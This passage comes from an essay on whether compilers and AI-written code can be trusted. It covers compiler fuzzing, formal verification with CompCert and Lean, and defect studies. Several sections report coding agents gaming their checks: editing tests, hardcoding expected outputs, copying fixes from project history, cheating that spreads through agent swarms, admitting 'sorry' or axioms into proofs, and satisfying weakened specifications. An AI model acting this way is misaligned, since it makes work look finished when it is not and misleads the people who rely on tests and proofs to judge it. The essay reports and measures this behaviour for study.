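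Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for the same effect in another way. They gave models the text of a bug report but not the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified. On projects outside the benchmark, no model did better than 53 percent. Some of this gap may exist because the benchmark's projects are more famous, but familiarity with those projects would also inflate the benchmark score.

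Even when code passes the tests fairly, the result leaves out much of what programmers care about, as it did with Ada. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that maintainers of three SWE-bench projects had reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. METR adjusted the figure to account for maintainers also rejecting some human fixes. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't respond to the reviews as a human contributor would, so the rejection rate should be lower for current agents working with feedback.

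### How often agents game their tests

An agent that can run tests can sometimes make them pass without doing the work. It can edit the tests, or write code that recognizes their inputs. For example, an agent asked to sort customers by name might write code that returns adams, Evans, Zhou whenever it receives those three names, and leaves every other list unsorted. In September 2025, researchers found that agents working on SWE-bench could find the fix by looking up later versions of a project in its stored history.

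To measure how often AI agents cheat on tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one set of these tasks. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating almost to zero.

Newer models vary enormously. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with results from 25 scenarios:

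| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates may not hold in ordinary work, because cheating depends heavily on the task and on how easy the tests are to get around. If they did, a team that gave an agent 500 tasks a week would get about 4 cheats from the model that cheats least and 314 from the one that cheats most. The ranking is still useful to a buyer alongside coding scores, since a model may score well because it games its tests.

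Seeing a teammate cheat can also lead an AI agent to cheat. Sumer Vaid's November 2026 study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2 percent of the others. A test of a single agent could therefore badly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

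Federal testers never had to worry that a compiler would find its own way to cheat on their tests. A vendor's staff would have had to plan the cheating and build it into the product, where someone might discover it. An AI agent can find a new way to cheat on each new set of tests, and its vendor may not know. *ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests helps, but the customer has to write them and keep them where the agent can't access them.

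### A C compiler written by agents

The Claude agents that wrote a C compiler in early 2026 had better tests than almost any other AI project. Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for about two weeks. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, using just under $20,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. They had no internet access, though the model had presumably seen a lot of compiler code in training.

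Carlini wrote little of the compiler but put great effort into its tests, because he expected Claude to solve the wrong problem if the tests measured the wrong thing. The Linux kernel caused particular difficulty. It was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini's solution used GCC as a reference:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
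2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault does not lie in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If it fails, narrow the search by moving some of those files over to GCC.
4. Let each agent work on faults in different files.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed about 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including the GCC developers' "torture tests".

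That is an impressive score for two weeks' work, but conformance suites demand more. On a suite the size of the COBOL core, 99 percent would leave about 44 failed tests. Under the Ada rule, a single failure would have been enough to deny a certificate. Under the COBOL rule, the vendor would have had a year to fix the faults, provided they did not come back. That condition might have been harder to meet than the deadline, because Carlini reported that towards the end of the work new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

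There were other failures:

- The compiler could not produce small enough code for the 16-bit stage in which Linux starts on an x86 processor. Its output exceeded 60 kilobytes, where the limit was 32, so it called on GCC for that part.
- Its assembler and linker, the programs that turn its output into a finished file, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- With all its optimizations on, it produced slower code than GCC did with none.
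- Soon after its release, users reported that on some systems it could not compile the "Hello, world" example in its own instructions, because it did not find the standard header files.

The slow code would have made FORTRAN fail in 1957, but the trouble with header files is more worrying for anyone relying on test results. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the project and was impressed by much of it, but he concluded that the compiler could not properly read the system's header files and instead had the definitions its tests needed written into it. He considered this its most serious problem because it suggested that the compiler would not work well beyond those tests.

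This was not necessarily cheating in Gray Swan's sense, because the agents were told to make the tests pass, and supplying a missing definition does that. A human team might have done the same for a day and then fixed it properly, knowing that customers would compile other programs. Measuring how far the compiler falls short requires testing it on programs that were not used to build it. This is fairly easy for C, because other software can generate as many new test programs as needed.

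## Bugs in trusted compilers and bugs in AI code

Soon after Anthropic released the C compiler that Claude's agents had written, someone ran 101 random programs from Csmith through it. The compiler miscompiled 14 of them, according to Regehr (2026), whose research group at the University of Utah built Csmith.

GCC and Clang miscompile valid programs too, though far more rarely, and their developers list the known bugs publicly. Clang does most of its optimization with LLVM, a collection of compiler parts that the Rust compiler and many others also use. LLVM's *May 2026 Archives by date* (2026) includes bug 195310, a miscompilation for ordinary PC processors with only light optimization switched on. Programmers therefore trust compilers whose occasional errors they could easily look up.

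### Finding miscompilations with random programs

A fixed test suite comes with the right answers, but nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. Random differential testing gets around this by comparing compilers with each other:

1. Generate a random program that has exactly one meaning under the language standard. Have it print a number calculated from the final values of its variables.
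2. Compile it with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimization settings.
3. Run the compiled versions and compare the numbers.
4. If they agree, throw the program away and generate another. If one differs, suspect the compiler in the minority.
5. Shrink the program. Delete a piece, and keep the deletion only if the program is still valid and the compilers still disagree. Repeat until nothing more can go.
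6. Report the few lines that remain. After the repair, start again, because a common bug can hide a rare one.

The first step is the hardest because the test program must not depend on behavior that the C standard leaves open. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behavior, and another 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several results. If the source code depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce programs that give different results. Csmith avoids them by tracking what each pointer refers to and putting a check around any arithmetic that might overflow.

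Shrinking can bring the same problem back. If the tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program reads whatever was already in memory, and the compilers disagree for a reason other than a compiler bug. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that the usual method, removing stretches of text, often left programs that were invalid or still too large to report. They built a reducer designed for C.

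Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith for three years and reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, though they found no such bugs in the proved parts of CompCert. A version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

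They also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. One early LLVM release miscompiled about 7.5 percent of them. The newest releases in the experiment miscompiled about 54 in a million (GCC 4.5.0) and 2 in a million (LLVM 2.8). These rates probably make the newest compilers look more reliable than they were, because their developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. But random programs combine features in ways that people seldom do, so ordinary code should run into fewer bugs.

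In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Le, Afshari and Su found a way to test a compiler without comparing it to another. They run a program on some input, note which statements never execute, delete some of those at random and compile the program again. The new version has to produce the same output for that input. But the compiler can't determine which statements that input will execute, so it may optimize the two versions quite differently.

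One starting point was a program from GCC's own test suite that every compiler handled correctly. It contained checks that would stop the program if a value was wrong, but none was, so the stop commands never ran. Deleting five of those commands made a function short enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimizations then relied on incompatible assumptions about a three-byte record, and Clang left out instructions that should have filled it in. In 11 months this method uncovered 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which made the compiler generate wrong code. One of the GCC bugs turned out to be why GCC was miscompiling a movie player.

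Any one generator of test programs gradually finds fewer bugs in compilers. In July 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith programs through LLVM overnight and found no bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) warn against concluding from such a result that no bugs remain, because every generator has biases that keep it away from some parts of a compiler. Their own generator, YARPGen, found bugs that earlier methods had missed, and a rewritten version that concentrates on loops found 122 more (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*).

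### How often these bugs reach real programs

A compiler bug harms users only if their own programs trigger it. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. For each bug, they built 309 packages from the Debian version of Linux, about 10 million lines of code, with the compiler from just before the fix and the compiler from just after. They added a warning to show when the compiler reached the faulty code and when the fault might have triggered. If the two compilers produced different object code, they ran the package's tests on both versions.

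| | 27 bugs from random testing | 10 bugs reported by users | 8 bugs from attempts at proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of bug and package | 8,284 | 3,070 | 2,472 |
| Compiler reached the faulty code | 70% | 65% | 43% |
| Fault may have triggered | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Object code differed | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Package's tests gave a different result | 1 case | 1 case | 0 cases |

Two of nearly 14,000 combinations produced a test failure, one in the command shell zsh and one in the database leveldb. This surprised the team so much that they repeated the analysis on SQLite, a database with unusually thorough tests. They found one more failure, in which the compiler had miscompiled the test program rather than the database.

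These tests could have missed some damage, because about 13 percent of the test runs crashed for unrelated reasons and a package's tests don't cover everything its users do. So the researchers also read a sample of the altered object code. Much of it behaved exactly as before, and most of the rest would go wrong only in very unusual circumstances. One bug had changed 52 functions, and the researchers thought none of them could fail.

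Bugs reported by users were no more dangerous to other people's programs than bugs found by random testing. This is probably because a bug that broke many ordinary programs would not last long in a compiler with millions of users. Wide use doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose a program that triggers a rare bug. In *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), AI agents wrote Rust programs that trigger known LLVM bugs. They also looked for harmless-looking changes to source code that would become exploitable if miscompiled.

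### Compiler testing with AI

In January 2026 Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, spent a few weeks writing a random tester for LLVM with the help of OpenAI's Codex, and found five bugs. In May he tried again on ptxas, the compiler that produces the final instructions for NVIDIA's graphics chips. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 a week later. Lebar never looked at the tester's code. He attributes the difference from January to better models.

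He then asked Claude to look for bugs in LLVM's source code, using 50 agents at a time. They reported almost two bugs a minute in the part that generates code for PC processors. This cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, and the reports were less reliable than those from random testing, where every find is a program that visibly goes wrong. But of the 30 or so reports that Lebar had examined, one described a very serious bug, in which LLVM could split an indivisible write to memory into two. Another part of the program might then read a half-written value, perhaps once in a hundred runs, so random tests would be unlikely to catch the bug.

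Other projects have had similar results:

- Testers that a language model helped to build for a family of machine-learning compilers found 88 bugs in 24-hour runs, against 16 for existing methods, according to *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025). Developers had confirmed 40 of them when the paper appeared.
- Google uses both a random tester and an AI system to check V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted 37 vulnerabilities from the random tester and 45 from the AI between April and September 2026.
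- In December 2026 Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported that the simplest of four ways of using a model to find bugs worked best. One was to ask Claude to prove that a program was correct and see where the proof failed. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Claude found a five-line program that reads memory after the program has given it up. Rust's compiler is supposed to reject such programs, but it had been accepting this kind for more than seven years.

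Models have been slower to repair such bugs than to find them. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (March 2026) tested frontier models on 334 old bugs from LLVM's optimizer, and the best model truly fixed less than 21 percent of them. Several stronger models have come out since, so that figure is probably out of date.

Finding these bugs doesn't mean that compilers have become less trustworthy. The bugs existed before anyone looked for them, and programs ran well enough despite them.

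### Why programmers blame their own code first

When a program fails, the programmer usually suspects their own code rather than the compiler. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, an essay by a specialist in language tools, describes a time when people wondered whether the compiler was at fault, and estimates that 99 percent of the time it wasn't. That figure is probably higher with today's compilers.

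A calculation with invented rates shows why. Suppose that 1 in 10 new pieces of code contains a mistake that makes it fail, and that the compiler spoils 1 piece in 100,000. Ignore the tiny chance that both happen at once. When a piece of code fails, the probability that the compiler is to blame is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0001.

The odds are 10,000 to 1 that the programmer made a mistake.

Now suppose the failure goes away when the programmer turns optimization off. This is evidence of a miscompilation, but some programming mistakes, such as reading a variable that was never set, can behave the same way. If turning optimization off removes the failure in 90 percent of miscompilations and 5 percent of programmers' mistakes, this result is 18 times as likely under a miscompilation. The odds in favor of a programmer's mistake fall to about 556 to 1, so the programmer should keep looking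 for one.

Suppose the programmer then shrinks the failing code to ten lines, checks them for undefined behavior and finds that three other compilers all give the same answer, which differs from the first compiler's. If 90 percent of miscompilations would pass this test, but only 1 in 1,000 programmers' mistakes would, the odds that the programmer is at fault fall by a further factor of 900, to 0.62 to 1, which puts the probability of a compiler bug at 62 percent. This is why compiler developers ask for a small, valid test case before they take a complaint seriously.

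A worse compiler is much more likely to be the cause of a failure. If Claude's C compiler broke ordinary code as often as it broke Csmith programs, 14 times in 101, there would be a 58 percent chance that it had caused any given failure, before the programmer had checked anything. Ordinary code is easier to compile, so the true figure should be lower.

AI-generated code adds another possible cause of a bug. The request may have left out something important, the model may have written a faulty program, or the compiler may have miscompiled it. If the first two each happen 1 time in 10, they are equally likely causes, and the compiler remains an unlikely one. A programmer who has read neither the code nor a precise specification has no good way to tell which of the first two caused the bug.

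### How small error rates add up

If each step of a job goes wrong with probability *e*, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 steps contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
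| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The last row is the rate at which LLVM 2.8 miscompiled Csmith programs, with each program counted as a step. A compiler has to be about that reliable before people can compile thousands of files without thinking about it. Even if a tool is right 99.9 percent of the time, someone who uses it for 1,000 decisions and checks none of them should expect one error on average.

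Real errors are seldom independent. If they always came in groups of ten, 1,000 steps at the same average rate would contain errors only about 10 percent of the time, but there would then be ten of them. Coding agents also correct themselves. If tests and retries remove nine errors out of ten, leaving only those the tests didn't catch, the error rate falls to 0.01 percent per step, and the chance of an error in 1,000 steps falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. This self-correction is a large part of why agents can finish long tasks.

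### Measured defects in AI-generated code

People also write faulty code, so a defect rate for AI-generated code is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by human developers and by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code and had fewer problems that would make it hard to maintain, but it contained more high-risk security flaws.

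In December 2025 CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, published a comparison of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. Its own tool found an average of 10.8 problems in each of the 320 changes that an AI had helped to write, and 6.4 in each of the 150 that seemed to be purely human. CodeRabbit benefits if people worry about AI code. The tasks also weren't assigned at random, so the AI may have worked on different ones. It is plausible that the AI-assisted changes had more problems, but the estimate that they had 1.7 times as many could easily be wrong.

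Studies that didn't compare AI with human programmers have produced the most alarming numbers. Veracode, a security company, gave more than 100 models 80 short tasks in which a particular security flaw was possible, and reported in July 2025 that 45 percent of the results contained the flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 200 larger tasks from real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, an agent produced working code for 61 percent of the tasks but secure code for only 10.5 percent, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. However, the study used only tasks on which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so it can't show whether agents are worse than people.

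When Veracode repeated its tests in October 2025, the newer GPT-5 avoided the flaw about 70 percent of the time, compared with an average of 55 percent for the models tested in July. All the models in these four studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are poor estimates for the models of December 2026. The more lasting finding is that code can work and still be insecure.

Claude's C compiler is a more recent example, and it allows a rough comparison with human work because Csmith has tested so many other compilers. Its 14 failures in 101 programs are far worse than the 54 in a million for GCC 4.5.0, though GCC had by then had more than 20 years of development. Regehr then tried to improve it:

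1. He ran YARPGen on the compiler until it miscompiled a program.
2. He used a reducer to shrink the program to a few lines.
3. He gave those lines to Codex, running GPT-5.3, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test.
4. He repeated this until an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found nothing.

It took 11 repairs. He then switched to Csmith, which he hadn't used to find any of those bugs, and another 200,000 or so programs produced no miscompilation either. If the compiler had miscompiled more than about 15 such programs in a million, a run that long would have included at least one miscompilation with 95 percent probability. So for the parts of C that these two generators cover, the repairs took the AI-written compiler from useless to respectable. It still didn't optimize much, though, and most bugs in GCC and Clang are in their optimizers.

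Regehr had half expected clumsy patches that would make the compiler worse. He didn't read or try to understand the AI-generated patches he got, and relied on 400,000 random tests as evidence that they worked. Few other kinds of program have a random test generator like Csmith and two good reference versions to compare with.

### Repeating, reporting and repairing a fault

Compiling the same source with the same compiler and settings normally reproduces a miscompilation, so programmers can study the fault and confirm a repair. A model may make a mistake in one run and not in the next, though its weaknesses are more regular than its individual mistakes. In Veracode's July tests, models failed 86 percent of the time on tasks that involved cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. A company can watch for such a weakness even if it can't predict which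 line will be wrong.

Programmers can usually cut a program that triggers a compiler bug down to a few lines, and the compiler's developers can then see the fault without knowing anything about the original program. A programmer can shrink a faulty AI-generated program in the same way, but this only helps to correct that program. Anything the agent had read may have caused the mistake, including the request, the existing code and the results of earlier commands. Removing some of this material may change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the mistake.

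Eline's objection about repair still holds, because developers can fix a specific bug in a compiler for all its users but can't correct a language model's weights as precisely. Training can make a type of mistake less common, as GPT-5's result on Veracode's tests suggests, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stop making it. Programs that earlier models wrote also keep their flaws until someone finds and fixes them.

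The last difference concerns tests. Random differential testing works because different compilers make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They had reason to expect worse, because an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found that separately written versions of the same program often failed on the same inputs. When one model writes both a program and its tests, the risk of a shared mistake is much greater. Suppose the model fails to handle customers without names in 10 percent of programs, and a separate tester overlooks that case 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the bug goes undetected in 2 percent of programs. If the same model writes the tests and always omits the case it omitted from the program, the bug goes undetected in the full 10 percent.

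A second model might help, but models trained on similar code may share some blind spots. A different method is safer. In Google's tests of V8, only about 25 percent of the vulnerabilities were found by both the random tester and the AI. Groß thinks this count misses some matches, and the overlap was roughly 60 percent in a separate experiment. Even at the higher figure, each method found many vulnerabilities that the other would have missed, so he recommends using both.

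## Proving that translated or generated code is correct

After 400,000 random tests of Claude's repaired C compiler found no miscompilations, Regehr could put an upper limit on how often it miscompiled programs, but he could not show that it never did. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors for every program and every input. To apply proofs to translation, computer scientists can either prove the compiler correct once or check each translation that an unproved compiler produces.

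### Proving the compiler once

CompCert, the C compiler that Xavier Leroy began in the 2000s, takes the first approach. A verified compiler, as Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines it, comes with a formal proof that it either reports an error or produces code that preserves the meaning of the source. In the notation of the containment test, with S for the C program and T for the assembly program, CompCert's theorem is roughly

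if Comp(S) = T, then Actual(T, x) ⊆ Allowed(S, x) for every input x.

CompCert's theorem guarantees that whenever the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the assembly program behaves only in ways that C allows for the source. If the source does something undefined, the guarantee covers the program's behavior up to that point. The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert will finish. A compiler that reported an error for every program would also satisfy it, and Leroy calls such a compiler verified, "although useless".

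CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate versions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, count 21 slots for such steps in version 3.17. In outline, the proof for nearly all of them goes like this:

1. Define when a state of the new version matches a state of the old one. For example, the number in register 3 must equal the value of the variable y.
2. Prove that both versions start in matching states.
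3. Prove that if the states match and the old version takes a step, the new version can take some number of steps, possibly none, that give the same visible results and end in a matching state.
4. Conclude that every run of the old version, as long as it does nothing undefined, has a matching run of the new one.
5. The new version is deterministic, so it has no other run on the same input. It therefore does only what the old version allows.

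If the second version does only what the first allows, and the third does only what the second allows, then the third does only what the first allows. The proofs therefore combine into one theorem about the whole series.

The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work, spread over five years, and contained 42,000 lines of code and proof. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

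CakeML is a similar compiler for a dialect of the language ML. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof system, so their proof covers the compiler's own machine code as well as the machine code it produces.

### What CompCert's proof leaves out

CompCert's theorem starts from a C program that other software has already parsed, and it ends with assembly. Anyone who relies on it also has to trust:

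- the preprocessor and parser, which read the C text
- the assembler and linker, which turn the assembly into a finished file
- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions
- assumptions about calls to the operating system and other outside code
- the proof checker, and the tools that turn the proved compiler into a program people can run.

The theorem also doesn't cover running time, so it would not rule out a branch like the one Clang added to the Kyber code.

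Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find bugs in these outer parts. In one case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The proof was still valid because the instruction's formal definition did not limit the size of the number. The assembler rejected the instruction. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the proved parts produced wrong code.

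### Who uses a verified compiler

In 2009 Leroy found that the code CompCert generated ran 7 percent slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level and 12 percent slower at the second. It ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code.

That last figure matters in aviation, where developers commonly switched off almost all optimizations so that regulators would accept the compiler more easily. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) explains that CompCert appeals to avionics developers partly because it lets them use optimized code. Nuclear engineers use CompCert too. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a system that generates C code for reactor safety equipment and compiles it with CompCert, avoiding any extension of C that the proof does not cover.

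For most other programmers, CompCert would make code slower to prevent an error that hardly ever affects real programs, as Marcozzi and colleagues found. The slowdown has sometimes been unacceptable even to people who care a great deal about proof. Developers adapted seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own proof of correctness, so that CompCert could compile it, but the result was too slow.

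Programmers relied on compilers for about 50 years before CompCert existed, so proof can't explain how they came to trust compilers. It does give some programmers a much stronger reason for that trust than tests could.

### Checking each translation

Amir Pnueli and his colleagues named the other approach translation validation in 1998. A separate program, the validator, compares the code before and after a translation and accepts the result only if it can show that the two agree. This check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the result.

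Alive2, which a group including Regehr published in 2021, does this for LLVM's optimizations. It turns the original and optimized versions of a function into logical formulas, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for an input on which the optimized version does something the original did not allow. Suppose an optimizer replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x. For 32-bit unsigned integers, the solver can find x = 2,147,483,648. Doubling that number wraps round to 0, so the original gives 0 but the replacement gives x. For signed integers, C leaves the overflow undefined, so the same replacement passes the check.

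Alive2 found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's test suite. But it checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so it can miss an error that appears in a later one.

CompCert uses translation validation to check how it assigns registers. Choosing registers well is complicated, so its developers left that algorithm unproved and instead proved a validator that checks every choice it makes. If the algorithm makes a mistake, CompCert reports an error. A compiler can also supply a proof with each output. The compiler for *COGENT* (2016), a language for systems software, does this when it produces C. George Necula proposed a general form of this idea in 1997, called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to run a checker.

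### An untrusted producer and a small checker

Nobody could prove a language model correct the way Leroy proved CompCert correct. The theorem would have to define which programs satisfy every possible English request, and the proof would have to account for billions of numbers that nobody designed individually. Checking one generated program requires a specification for only that program and no knowledge of the model.

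A proof checker can be much simpler than the agent that writes the proof. Finding a proof may take an agent thousands of attempts, but a small program can check one mechanically by confirming that each step follows from the rules of logic. If a model finds a valid proof in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Because the checker rejects the failures, using a less reliable model costs more money but doesn't make the accepted program less reliable.

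Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, a person could write this specification:

`∀ xs, Sorted (sort xs) ∧ Perm (sort xs) xs`

A sorting program is correct if, for every list xs, its result is in order and is a rearrangement of xs. An agent might then write a program that returns an empty list unchanged, since it is already sorted. Given a longer list, the program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the number it set aside in front of the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given [3, 1, 3], it sorts [1, 3] and inserts 3 to get [1, 3, 3].

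The agent also has to write a proof, which could run like this:

1. Inserting x into a list adds x and leaves everything else in it.
2. Inserting x into a sorted list gives a sorted list. Everything before x is smaller than x, and everything after it is at least as large.
3. The empty list satisfies the specification.
4. If the program sorts every list of length n correctly, steps 1 and 2 show that it does so for length n + 1. So it sorts every list correctly.

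If the agent had reversed the comparison, step 2 would be false, so it would have no valid proof. A person who has read the specification can use the program without reading the code or the proof.

An agent can still try to get around the checker. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and accepts new axioms without proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes mechanical checks that reject both, followed by two more checks for proofs that pass the mechanical ones but are not genuine.

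The checker can have bugs too, and in 2026 Lean's checker had a type of bug that can let a false proof through. Several people have therefore written independent checkers for Lean proofs. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), disagreements between these checkers expose bugs that one checker alone would miss.

### Specifications that useless code satisfies

As in the customer example, leaving out or weakening the condition about rearrangement lets other programs through:

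| Specification | A program that satisfies it | Result for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in order | Always return an empty list | [] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Return that many zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is in order and contains the same values | Sort, but drop repeats | [1, 3] |
| It is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | Sort | [1, 3, 3] |

A checker would accept a valid proof for every row. The third is the most dangerous because the program works until two customers have the same name.

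Real specifications have similar gaps. Kim Morrison's lean-zip project includes a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) calls this property essential, but a program that copied its input without compressing anything would satisfy it too. Lorica also describes a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold by making it stop storing the data. The altered database passed the tests, and it could have been proved correct against a specification that did not mention storage.

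People tend to notice mistakes that make a specification too strong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone trying to prove it will fail and look for the reason. Mistakes that make a specification too weak are harder to notice because they only make the proof easier. When Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert's theorems into Lean, the translated files compiled without errors, but the first audit found that 1,091 of the theorems had become the statement "True", which is trivial to prove.

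More attempts increase the chance that a wrong program will satisfy the specification because of a gap in it. Letting an agent keep trying therefore requires a better specification than asking it once.

### What AI systems had proved by late 2026

This kind of work was still hard for AI systems in 2025. Nearly every attempt failed on CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in which a model has to write the specification, the program and the proof, and *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that all the methods tested did poorly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) supplied the specifications, so models had to write only the program and proof. They succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27 percent in Lean.

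AI models quickly got better at writing proofs. On VERINA, another Lean benchmark, the best general model in mid-2025 proved fewer than 5 percent of the programs correct on its first attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* page now lists scores of 100 percent for the company's own system and 96.8 percent for a competitor's. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof contained 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores.

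Agents have also proved properties of software that people use:

- Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, worked on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. People reviewed the specifications, and agents wrote most of the proofs.
- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal.
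- With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude turn existing random tests of 123 open-source libraries into proofs, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported the length, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) set out the limits.

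| Software | Lines of proof | What the proof shows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt, 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | The code computes what the published standards specify and never stops with an error | Leaks through timing, or a miscompilation |
| Signal's library | 6.5 million | An attacker can't break stated security properties | A mistake in 26,000 trusted lines |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million | No crash from 239 starting points, for inputs under 64 MB | Wrong answers, or crashes from elsewhere |

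SymCrypt's proof is about the Rust source, so its users still have to trust the Rust compiler. The other two proofs are about machine code, so they would fail if a miscompilation broke the property being proved. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to prove properties of compiled programs. If the approach spreads, some programmers will be able to check AI-generated code without having to trust the compiler.

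CompCert now has a Lean version. One expert directed agents for about six weeks, and they completed 4,908 proofs using 83.5 billion tokens, most of them text the agents reread. Three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents had CompCert's existing proofs to work from, which made the task much easier than designing a verified compiler. But they then improved the compiler while keeping it proven correct. After 24 hours of work, GPT-6 Astra had a version whose compiled code ran in 11.7 percent less time than the original CompCert's on 29 small programs, and 6.9 percent less on ten larger tests. If that holds for ordinary software, it would close much of the speed gap that kept programmers from using CompCert.

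### Will proof become ordinary practice?

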